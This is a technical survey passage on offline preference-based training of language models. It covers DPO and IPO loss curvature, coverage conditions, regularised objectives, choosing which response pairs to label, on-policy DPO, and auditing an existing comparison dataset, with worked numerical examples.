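Good coverage helps little if the loss barely changes in response to errors. For a broad family of direct methods, *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* (Agarwal, Dann and Marinov, 2025) proves a bound that depends on both coverage and the loss's sensitivity to errors. In each context, the coverage condition centres each candidate policy's log-probabilities by subtracting their average under the data policy. Errors in these centred values must not be much larger under the best policy than in the data. This is relative coverage with the data policy as the reference.

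The second factor is the loss's curvature, meaning how quickly the loss rises as a gap moves away from its best value. The curvature of DPO's logistic loss falls exponentially with the size of the gap, for the same reason that lopsided pairs carry little information. IPO's squared loss has the same curvature at every gap.

The flat region is a practical problem because DPO tends to move the policy into it. With one label per pair, the logistic loss may have no finite optimum, so training keeps widening the gap. The squared loss has a target for the gap, so training narrows the gap if it overshoots.

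Agarwal and colleagues tested this on the Reddit summaries with a 770-million-parameter T5 model and Gemini 1.0 Ultra as the judge. Both versions of the logistic loss improved for about 2,000 steps and then collapsed, while the squared loss improved at a similar rate and stayed stable. By the end, the average gap in log-ratios was 73 for DPO and 4.7 for IPO. DPO's β was 0.1, so a gap of 73 implies a win rate of 99.9%. The measured curvature was 0.00066 for the logistic loss and 2.0 for the squared loss.

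They also replaced the anchor in the loss with a uniform policy. With the squared loss, this made the summaries slightly but consistently worse.

The guarantee for the squared loss requires that some candidate policy reproduce the preferences under a model in which win rates rise linearly with the utility gap. Agarwal and colleagues concede that this model is less realistic than Bradley–Terry. Better curvature also does not remove the need for coverage, as IPO's failure in the three-response example shows.

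### When a regularised goal needs less data

The results so far address two different goals. Huang and colleagues use the penalty as a tool and measure the loss in value without the penalty. Others treat the regularised objective as the goal, which makes sense for a team that wants to stay close to the reference policy, for example to keep the model fluent. The second goal can need much less data.

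With a KL penalty, the loss on the regularised objective works out to exactly

J(best) − J(π) = β × KL(π, best),

and this is nearly flat around the best policy. Suppose the best policy sends the steps 80% of the time and the link 20%. Sending the steps 75% of the time gives a KL divergence of 0.007, and sending them 70% of the time gives 0.028. Twice the error costs about four times as much. Errors in the estimates shrink like 1/√N, so the loss can shrink like 1/N.

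Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, show what coverage this fast rate requires. Earlier proofs of it needed coverage of all policies. Their learner subtracts an uncertainty penalty from each fitted utility before it computes the KL-regularised policy, and it then needs coverage of the best regularised policy only. Leaving out constants and the size of the utility class, the number of comparisons is of order

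C / (β × ε),

where ε is the loss the team will accept and C is now the largest density ratio for the best regularised policy. With C = 10, β = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, this is 10,000, while the C/ε² that plain value requires is 100,000. Zhao and colleagues also prove that the factor C is unavoidable for small ε. So even when the KL penalty is part of the goal, this guarantee needs pessimism on top of it.

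With a chi-squared penalty, the number of comparisons needed no longer includes the coverage factor and is of order 1/(βε). A learner that uses its fitted utilities without adjustment achieves this. In simulations with different anchors, how well the anchor covered the best policy affected the loss under the KL objective but had almost no effect under the chi-squared objective.

For plain value, the 1/(βε) bound does not remove the need for coverage. The chi-squared penalty changes which policy is best, and the new best policy avoids responses that the anchor rarely sends. To compete with a comparator on plain value, a team has to make β small enough that the comparator's penalty, about βC, is no larger than ε. Setting β = ε/C turns 1/(βε) back into C/ε², so the bound depends on coverage through the choice of β.

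*Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) studies the fast rate for the forward KL divergence, which swaps the two policies in the penalty.

A fixed dataset also limits how closely DPO-style learning can approach the best regularised policy. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) proves that for any learner given N comparisons from the reference policy, the KL divergence from the best regularised policy to the learned one is at least of order C/N in the worst case, once N is large. C compares how much the features vary within contexts under the best policy and under the policy that produced the pairs. It is also a relative measure, since features that never vary within a context don't affect it. A learner can avoid this limit by using new comparisons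 drawn from its own policy as it improves.

### When the responses came from another model

Most of these guarantees assume that the reference policy generated the responses in the comparison data, but often it didn't. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of UltraFeedback, a public dataset with responses from many models, including GPT-4. A team that trains a small open model on this dataset can't compute the probabilities that GPT-4 assigned to its responses.

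The DPO loss remains valid in this case because its derivation never uses the data policy. But the file's coverage now depends on the other models that supplied the responses. Kim and colleagues note that their lower bound then requires the coverage of whichever model that was, and Agarwal and colleagues keep the data and reference policies separate throughout.

The mismatch undermines penalties that use distance from the anchor to measure uncertainty. With the same 70/25/5 anchor, suppose the downloaded file came from a model that sends the steps 1% of the time, the link 50% and the joke 49%. Always sending the steps has a chi-squared divergence of only 0.43 from the anchor, so the penalty for it is small. If the anchor had produced 1,000 pairs, the standard error of this policy's estimated advantage over the anchor would be about 0.03. With 1,000 pairs from the downloaded file, it is about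 0.14, because the steps hardly appear. The penalty therefore understates the squared error by a factor of 21.

Rafailov and colleagues propose training the reference policy on the preferred responses, which brings it closer to the comparison data. But the reference policy then imitates only the preferred responses, while the policy that generated the data also produced the rejected ones.

Barla and colleagues avoid the problem by measuring uncertainty from the file itself. Their method, PEPO, splits the file into several parts and trains a separate DPO-style policy on each. The policies should agree where the data are plentiful. For each response, PEPO takes the lowest of their implicit utilities as a cautious estimate, then finds the best KL-regularised policy for these estimates.

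Taking the lowest value makes sense only if all the policies' utilities share the same zero point, but implicit utilities include an arbitrary constant in every context. Barla and colleagues therefore subtract each policy's average implicit utility over the responses to that prompt in the other parts of the file. This makes the data policy the reference, and the learner needs only that policy's responses, not its probabilities.

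Barla and colleagues prove a single-policy guarantee for PEPO with a finite set of prompts and responses, each with its own free value. The subtraction works best when the same prompt appears in several parts of the dataset, which is unusual in preference data for language models, so the theory fits practice only loosely. PEPO also takes more compute to run. It proposes an answer from one policy and accepts it with a probability that depends on the others, so prompts on which the policies disagree take longer. Barla and colleagues report that PEPO improved on DPO in tests on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and one with 34 billion.

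## Choosing which pairs to compare

Before buying labels, a team can choose which pairs the judges will compare. It can also predict how precisely those pairs will estimate a utility difference, because the variance of the estimate depends mostly on the pairs and only slightly on the judges' choices.

### One budget, five plans

Suppose the chatbot has five possible answers to a question and the team can collect 400 comparisons. The chatbot currently sends answer R, which is the reference, and the other four might be better. If all five are roughly evenly matched, comparing a pair n times estimates their utility difference with a variance of about 4/n. When two answers are compared indirectly, through other answers, the variances combine like electrical resistances.

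| Plan | Variance, alternative against R | Largest variance between two alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| R against each alternative, 100 times | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Every pair, 40 times | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| A chain starting at R, 100 times per link | 0.04 to 0.16 | 0.12 |
| R against each alternative about 68 times, every other pair about 21 times | 0.034 | 0.052 |
| R against one alternative, 400 times | 0.01 for that one, infinite for the rest | Infinite |

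A pessimistic learner scores each alternative by its advantage over R. Comparing every pair equally often measures those advantages as well as comparing each alternative only with R does, and it measures the differences between alternatives twice as well. Only 160 of the 400 comparisons then include R, but the rest also help measure the advantages because they link each alternative to R indirectly through the other three.

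The plan with 68 and 21 comparisons is the best if only differences from R matter. For K evenly matched responses, the resistance formula is minimised when each pair that includes R gets 1 + √K times as many comparisons as each pair that doesn't. With 100 responses, R then appears in only 18% of the comparisons, and the variance is 40% lower than if R appeared in all of them.

Using all 400 comparisons on one alternative is more than three times as precise as the other plans, provided the team picks the right alternative. But a team that already knew which one was best would hardly need the labels. A team with a strong hunch could use 200 comparisons on its favourite and divide the other 200 among the remaining three, giving a variance of 0.02 for the favourite and 0.06 for each of the others.

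### Designing for feature differences

The same problem arises with a large pool of prompts, several answers to each, and utility that is linear in d known features. Let q_i be the share of the budget that goes to candidate pair i, with feature difference z_i. The difference covariance is then

Σ_D(q) = Σ_i q_i z_i z_i′,

and the team chooses the shares to minimise

max over z in Z of z′ Σ_D(q)⁻¹ z,

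where Z is the set of differences that matter. Statisticians call the solution a G-optimal design. If the team knew the comparator, Z would contain a single difference. Usually the comparator is the best policy, which the labels are supposed to help find, so Z has to include every difference that might turn out to matter.

A 1960 theorem by Kiefer and Wolfowitz shows that the smallest achievable maximum is exactly d when Z consists of the pairs that the team can compare and these span d directions. The design that achieves this also maximises the determinant of Σ_D(q), a property known as D-optimality. The five answers to the chatbot's question vary in four directions, so the largest variance can be no lower than (4/400) × 4 = 0.04, which comparing every pair equally often achieved.

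The difference in average features between any two policies that choose from the pool is an average of such pair differences, so the squared coefficient C_lin² is at most d, whichever of the two is the reference. A designed file therefore gives the global coverage that files sampled from language models usually lack, though only for answers in the pool. With this coverage, the choice of reference matters much less, and a greedy learner is reasonably safe.

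Scheid, Boursier and colleagues (2024) use this to plan labelling in *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF*. Their method computes the design, sends all the chosen pairs to the judges in one batch, fits the weights once, and picks the answer with the highest estimated utility. With d features and T labels, its loss on the worst prompt is of order d/√T, up to logarithmic factors, however many answers the pool contains. They also prove that no method can achieve a better rate in the worst case. The constants in the upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of about 18,000, and with 100 features and a million labels, the upper bound is still larger than the largest possible loss.

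The design requires access to the whole pool in advance. Scheid and colleagues prove that if prompts arrive one at a time and may be chosen adversarially, no rule for picking pairs can guarantee that the loss shrinks to zero.

### When random prompts are good enough

Most teams pick prompts at random. *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (Mukherjee, Lalitha et al., 2024) gives an example in which this works badly. Suppose the two answers differ in the same way on 999 of 1,000 questions and in another way on the last. With 1,000 comparisons on random questions, the last question gets one comparison on average and none about 37% of the time, whereas an optimal design gives it 500.

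*Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (Das, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) proves a stronger result with a similar construction. When there are far fewer labels than prompts, random sampling will probably miss the one unusual prompt, and the fitted weights then favour the wrong answer to it. With 10,000 prompts and 500 labels, this happens at least 90% of the time, and the loss on that prompt is 9.2.

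Both results measure the error on the worst question, but a policy's value is an average over questions. In the second example the average loss is 9.2/10,000, or about 0.0009. In the example with 1,000 questions, the best design for average value gives the odd question one comparison in a thousand, the same share it gets on average from random sampling. Giving it half the comparisons makes sense if a mistake on a rare question, such as bad medical advice, would be a disaster. Otherwise the team should put differences in average features between policies into Z, so that rare questions count in proportion to how often customers ask them.

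In experiments by Mukherjee and colleagues, choosing pairs deliberately reduced the number of judgements needed, though under favourable conditions. On 2,000 questions from Nectar, a public dataset of model answers, with five answers each, their design needed 150 rankings to match the ranking error that the best competing method reached with 500. On 2,000 questions from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, it needed 300 comparisons where competing methods, including random choice, needed 1,000. The judges were simulated from a model fitted to the real labels, so utility was linear in the features by construction.

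Das and colleagues select batches of the prompts and pairs with the widest error bars. They tested this on film reviews, with GPT-2 as the model and a sentiment classifier supplying the preferences. A utility model trained on 5% of a pool of 5,000 pairs was more accurate than one trained on a random 40%. On Anthropic's data, their policy won 60 to 40 against one trained on random pairs. But they had built the training pool so that 56% of its pairs were close calls, compared with 43% in the source data. They note that random selection is more likely to do badly in such a pool.

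### Near ties and wide gaps

Optimal designs shrink the widest error bars, which can waste labels. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, point out that if the interval for a utility gap runs from 1 to 5, the learner already knows which answer is better. An interval from −0.1 to 0.2 is much narrower but leaves the question open. Their rule picks the pair with the largest value of

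(half-width of the interval) − |estimated gap|,

which is how far the interval must shrink to exclude zero.

They illustrate the saving with d unrelated pairs, one with a small gap ε and the rest with a gap of 1. To get every winner right, always measuring the widest interval takes on the order of d/ε² labels, while their rule takes on the order of d + 1/ε². With d = 100 and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 labels against 200, leaving out constants and logarithms. On Anthropic's data, choosing pairs by their rule gave better predictions of held-out preferences than random selection, D-optimal design, or the method of Das and colleagues. D-optimal design did well early on but then fell behind.

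The pair with a gap of 0.1 matters least to a policy's value, though, because choosing the wrong answer loses only 0.1. A team that can accept that loss should leave the pair unresolved. Zhao and Jun reply that a reward model should rank all the answers correctly, not just find the best one, but they leave open how its accuracy affects the policy a team trains with it.

Evenly matched pairs carry the most information about their own utility gap, which is another argument for comparing near ties. With shared features, however, two answers may be close in utility because they are nearly identical, and comparing them then reveals almost nothing about the weights. Scheid and colleagues make this point about pairing two good answers with similar features.

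To see the trade-off, take one feature with a weight of 1 and suppose the team can choose how much the two answers differ in it:

| Utility gap | Information about the gap, p(1−p) | Information about the weight, gap² × p(1−p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.235 | 0.059 |
| 1 | 0.197 | 0.197 |
| 2.4 | 0.076 | 0.439 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.166 |

The most informative pair for estimating the weight has a gap of about 2.4, at which labelers choose the better answer 92% of the time. One such label gives more information about the weight than seven labels on pairs with a gap of 0.5. Near ties are most useful when the answers differ a lot in ways that cancel, such as a complete but cold answer against an incomplete but warm one. Those labels give a precise estimate of the trade-off between the two features.

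Many training recipes pair the best answer with the worst. In one recipe that *BEACON* (2025) describes, the current model generates 16 answers to each prompt and a reward model scores them. The highest-scoring answer becomes the winner and the lowest-scoring one the loser. If utilities are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the best and worst of 16 differ by about 3.5 on average. A human label on such a pair gives about a ninth as much information about the utility gap as a label on an evenly matched pair. It is still quite informative about what separates good answers from bad ones, but the recipe never compares two good answers, and a well-trained policy mostly has to choose between good answers. The reward model also supplies the labels, so the policy can only learn from these pairs what the reward model has already learned.

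Filtering pairs after labelling is riskier than choosing them beforehand. Under Bradley–Terry, choosing pairs by their features doesn't change the probability of any label, but discarding labels that disagree with a scorer does. If one answer beats another in 73% of comparisons and the other 27% are discarded, the remaining labels are unanimous and the estimated utility gap grows without limit.

Work on DPO supports choosing both large-margin pairs and difficult ones. *Reveal the Mystery of DPO* (2025) proves that training converges faster on pairs with large margins in both reward and the current policy's probabilities, as long as the two agree. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) uses the gap in implicit utility to select pairs that are difficult for the model, and reports better results than margin-based selection on tests of reward models and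 chat quality. These findings are compatible because the proof concerns how quickly training converges, not how much information each label provides.

### More answers or more prompts

A team with a fixed number of labels can compare many answers to each of a few prompts, or a few answers to each of many prompts. If utility is linear in shared features and the answers are random draws from the data policy, each comparison adds the same amount to Σ_D on average either way. In that case, using more prompts is safer, because answers to different prompts are likely to differ in different features.

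The balance shifts toward more comparisons per prompt when the features miss much of what makes an answer good. In the extreme case where every answer has its own utility, linking K answers to one prompt takes at least K − 1 comparisons, and a single pair leaves all the other answers unconnected. Lee and colleagues' gains from differencing with 64 or more answers per prompt came from numerical ratings, so they don't establish that comparisons would give similar gains.

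Generating answers is usually much cheaper than having people judge them, so a team doesn't need to label everything it generates. Eight answers to a prompt give 28 possible pairs, and the team can choose the most useful one to label. Scheid and colleagues describe the usual practice as generating up to a few dozen answers and picking two at random.

### Drawing each batch from the updated policy

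Letting the policy generate new pairs as it learns can also improve coverage. In each round of on-policy DPO, the current policy generates two answers to each prompt, a judge picks the better one, and DPO trains the policy on these labels before the next round.

Kim and colleagues explain why this can need far fewer labels. In their C/N lower bound for pairs from the starting policy, the coverage coefficient C stays the same however many labels the team collects. With updating, it falls as the policy improves. If r_k is the distance between the current policy's weights and the best policy's weights, their bound for the next round has the form

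r_{k+1}² = s × C(r_k),

where s shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the batch size. C(r) is the worst coverage coefficient of any policy within distance r of the best one, and it is at most e^(2r).

Here is what the recursion gives if C(r) equals that upper limit, the starting distance is 3 and s is 0.001:

| Round | Coverage coefficient of the sampling policy | Error after the round |
|---|---|---|
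| 1 | 403 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 3.6 | 0.060 |
| 3 | 1.13 | 0.034 |
| 4 | 1.07 | 0.033 |

Four batches from the starting policy would leave an error of about 0.32, and reaching 0.033 would take about 380 batches. Most of the improvement comes from the second round, because by then the policy already generates answers similar to the best policy's.

Even with updating, a poor start requires larger batches, because each batch must have at least on the order of C labels for the theorem to apply. Ignoring the range of the weights, reaching an error of ε takes about C/ε² labels from the starting policy, or about the larger of 1/ε² and C × ln(1/ε) with updating. Kim and colleagues suggest using more labels early, when coverage is poor, and late, when precision matters, with fewer in between.

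They also combine updating with optimal design so that two rounds are enough. Half of each batch comes from the current policy and half from a distribution that they compute before training. To build this distribution, they first find a mixture of answers to each prompt that keeps the largest width small when they measure every answer relative to the mixture's average. The mixture acts as a reference policy. They then choose how often to use each prompt. The method needs on the order of d/ε² labels, again leaving out the range of the weights, and this number no longer depends on the starting policy's coverage.

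The two-round method is harder to use with a language model because the team must solve a design problem for every prompt and needs a way to generate the answers that the design specifies. This is feasible if the team selects from a pool of existing answers, but the guarantee then covers only that pool.

Kim and colleagues' main experiments test updating, not the two-round design. On Reddit summaries, a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model kept improving over five rounds of on-policy DPO. DPO on the first batch alone stopped improving early and then got worse. They also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on general chat and measured its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for answer length:

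| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 32.0% |
| Offline DPO, three passes | 41.3% |
| On-policy DPO, round 1 | 39.8% |
| On-policy DPO, round 2 | 43.2% |
| On-policy DPO, round 3 | 45.4% |

These results fit the theory but don't isolate its mechanism. The on-policy learner gets newly labelled pairs in each round, while the offline learner reuses its old ones, so the on-policy learner has more labels as well as better-chosen pairs. A cleaner test would give the offline learner the same number of new labelled pairs, sampled from the starting policy.

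Updating can also go wrong if judges don't follow Bradley–Terry. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) studies IPO, the squared-loss alternative to DPO. With a uniform anchor, IPO gives the highest probability to the response with the best average win rate against the data policy. Suppose A beats B 55% of the time, A beats C 55% of the time, and B beats C 95% of the time. IPO still ranks B first whenever C makes up more than a ninth of the sampled responses, because B beats C far more often than A does. Under Bradley–Terry these win rates couldn't occur, and the data policy wouldn't affect the ranking. When each policy also generates the next round's data, Chen and colleagues prove that training can oscillate if preferences are cyclic, or collapse onto a few responses if they are strongly ordered. They also identify settings that prevent both.

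### Does pair selection help when training language models?

The rule used to build pairs can greatly affect the trained policy. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (2026) compares rules for turning scored answers into DPO pairs, using the same base model, scorer, pool and number of pairs (4,000). A rule that applied a hard gate to the scores led to a policy that met its target on 31.1% of attempts, compared with 13.4% for a rule that added the scores together. On a measure that allows 16 attempts, the results were 0.758 and 0.596, respectively. A score that is good at finding the best answers doesn't necessarily produce good training pairs, because DPO learns only from the winner and loser in each pair.

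Even so, clever selection may not reliably beat chance. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) studies pair selection in online DPO with the prompts, starting model, labelling budget and training budget held fixed, and finds that random selection is hard to improve on. This is at odds with the large savings that Das and colleagues and Mukherjee and colleagues report. One plausible explanation is that random pairs from an improving policy already cover the answers that matter, which leaves less for a selection rule to add. The earlier experiments selected from fixed pools, and some used linear features that matched what the designs assume.

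Selection also changes what training optimises when the model is imperfect. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) shows that choosing pairs from a pool by a rule generally biases an estimate of how to increase expected utility, so training improves a version of the objective altered by that rule. The paper describes this bias as acceptable because it is deliberate, but a team should check that it shifts training in a useful direction.

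Any rule for choosing pairs needs good answers in the pool. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) emphasises that DPO has no direct signal to raise the probability of an excellent answer that never appears in a comparison. The paper's theorem is that the answer's probability won't change at all, which seems too strong. Unseen responses gained probability in Song and colleagues' simulation, though not because the comparisons favoured them.

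### Auditing an existing file

Before training on an existing comparison dataset, a team can check whether the data supports a particular change from the reference policy to a candidate policy. The check requires the dataset, a feature vector for each answer, and unlabelled answers from both policies.

1. **Check the connections.** For each prompt, draw the comparison graph and see whether the candidate and the reference put the same total probability on each component. If they don't, as with most language-model files, the rest of the audit depends on shared features.
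2. **Look for missing directions.** Compute the feature difference for every pair and build Σ_D. Eigenvalues near zero mark directions that hardly vary within pairs. Then compute m, the candidate's average feature vector minus the reference's on the same prompts. A missing direction matters only if m has a component along it.
3. **Measure relative coverage.** Compute m′Σ_D⁻¹m, which is C_lin². For evenly matched pairs, the standard error of the estimated difference in value is about 2 × C_lin/√N. If the matrix needs a ridge term, repeat the calculation with a term a tenth as large. A coefficient that rises almost tenfold comes from the ridge term and not from the data.
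4. **Allow for lopsided pairs.** Once there is a fitted model, weight each pair by its estimated p(1−p) and recompute the variance. If it rises a lot, many of the pairs that seemed to provide coverage carry little information.

Suppose a file has 2,000 evenly matched pairs. In 1,900 of them the answers differ by one unit of completeness, and in the other 100 by one unit of warmth. The candidate's answers are half a unit more complete and half a unit warmer than the reference's. Then

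C_lin² = 0.25/0.95 + 0.25/0.05 = 5.3,

and the standard error is about 0.10. Nearly all of it comes from warmth. If the team hopes for an improvement of 0.1, this file can't confirm it.

Suppose the candidate also answers 2% of customers in the wrong language, and language never varies within a pair. The coefficient is then infinite, but the resulting error may be limited. If the team is confident that the weight on language is at most 3, the unmeasured part of the difference in value is at most 0.02 × 3 = 0.06. This limit comes from the team's judgement, and more labels of the same kind won't tighten it.

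The audit also shows which new pairs to buy. Let M be the information matrix, Σ_i p_i(1−p_i) z_i z_i′. Adding a pair with feature difference z and win probability p reduces the variance m′M⁻¹m by

p(1−p) × (m′M⁻¹z)² / (1 + p(1−p) × z′M⁻¹z).

The team can compute this for every candidate pair and pick the one with the largest reduction, using 1/4 for p(1−p) if it has no better estimate. In the example, adding 100 pairs that differ in warmth would cut the standard error from 0.103 to 0.074, while adding 100 that differ in completeness instead would leave it almost unchanged.

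Liu, Ghaffari and colleagues (2025) study this kind of top-up for data from users with different tastes in *Offline Clustering of Preference Learning with Active-data Augmentation*. Their method picks new pairs along the direction that the existing data cover least. They prove that when a few weak directions limit performance, one targeted comparison can be worth as much as d ordinary ones. In their experiments, which started each method with 20% of the data and ran for 500 rounds of learning, targeted pairs did 57.5% better than random ones. The method strengthens the weakest direction whether or not the candidate policy depends on it. If the team has a candidate, the variance formula is a better guide, because it ignores directions in which the candidate and the reference don't differ.
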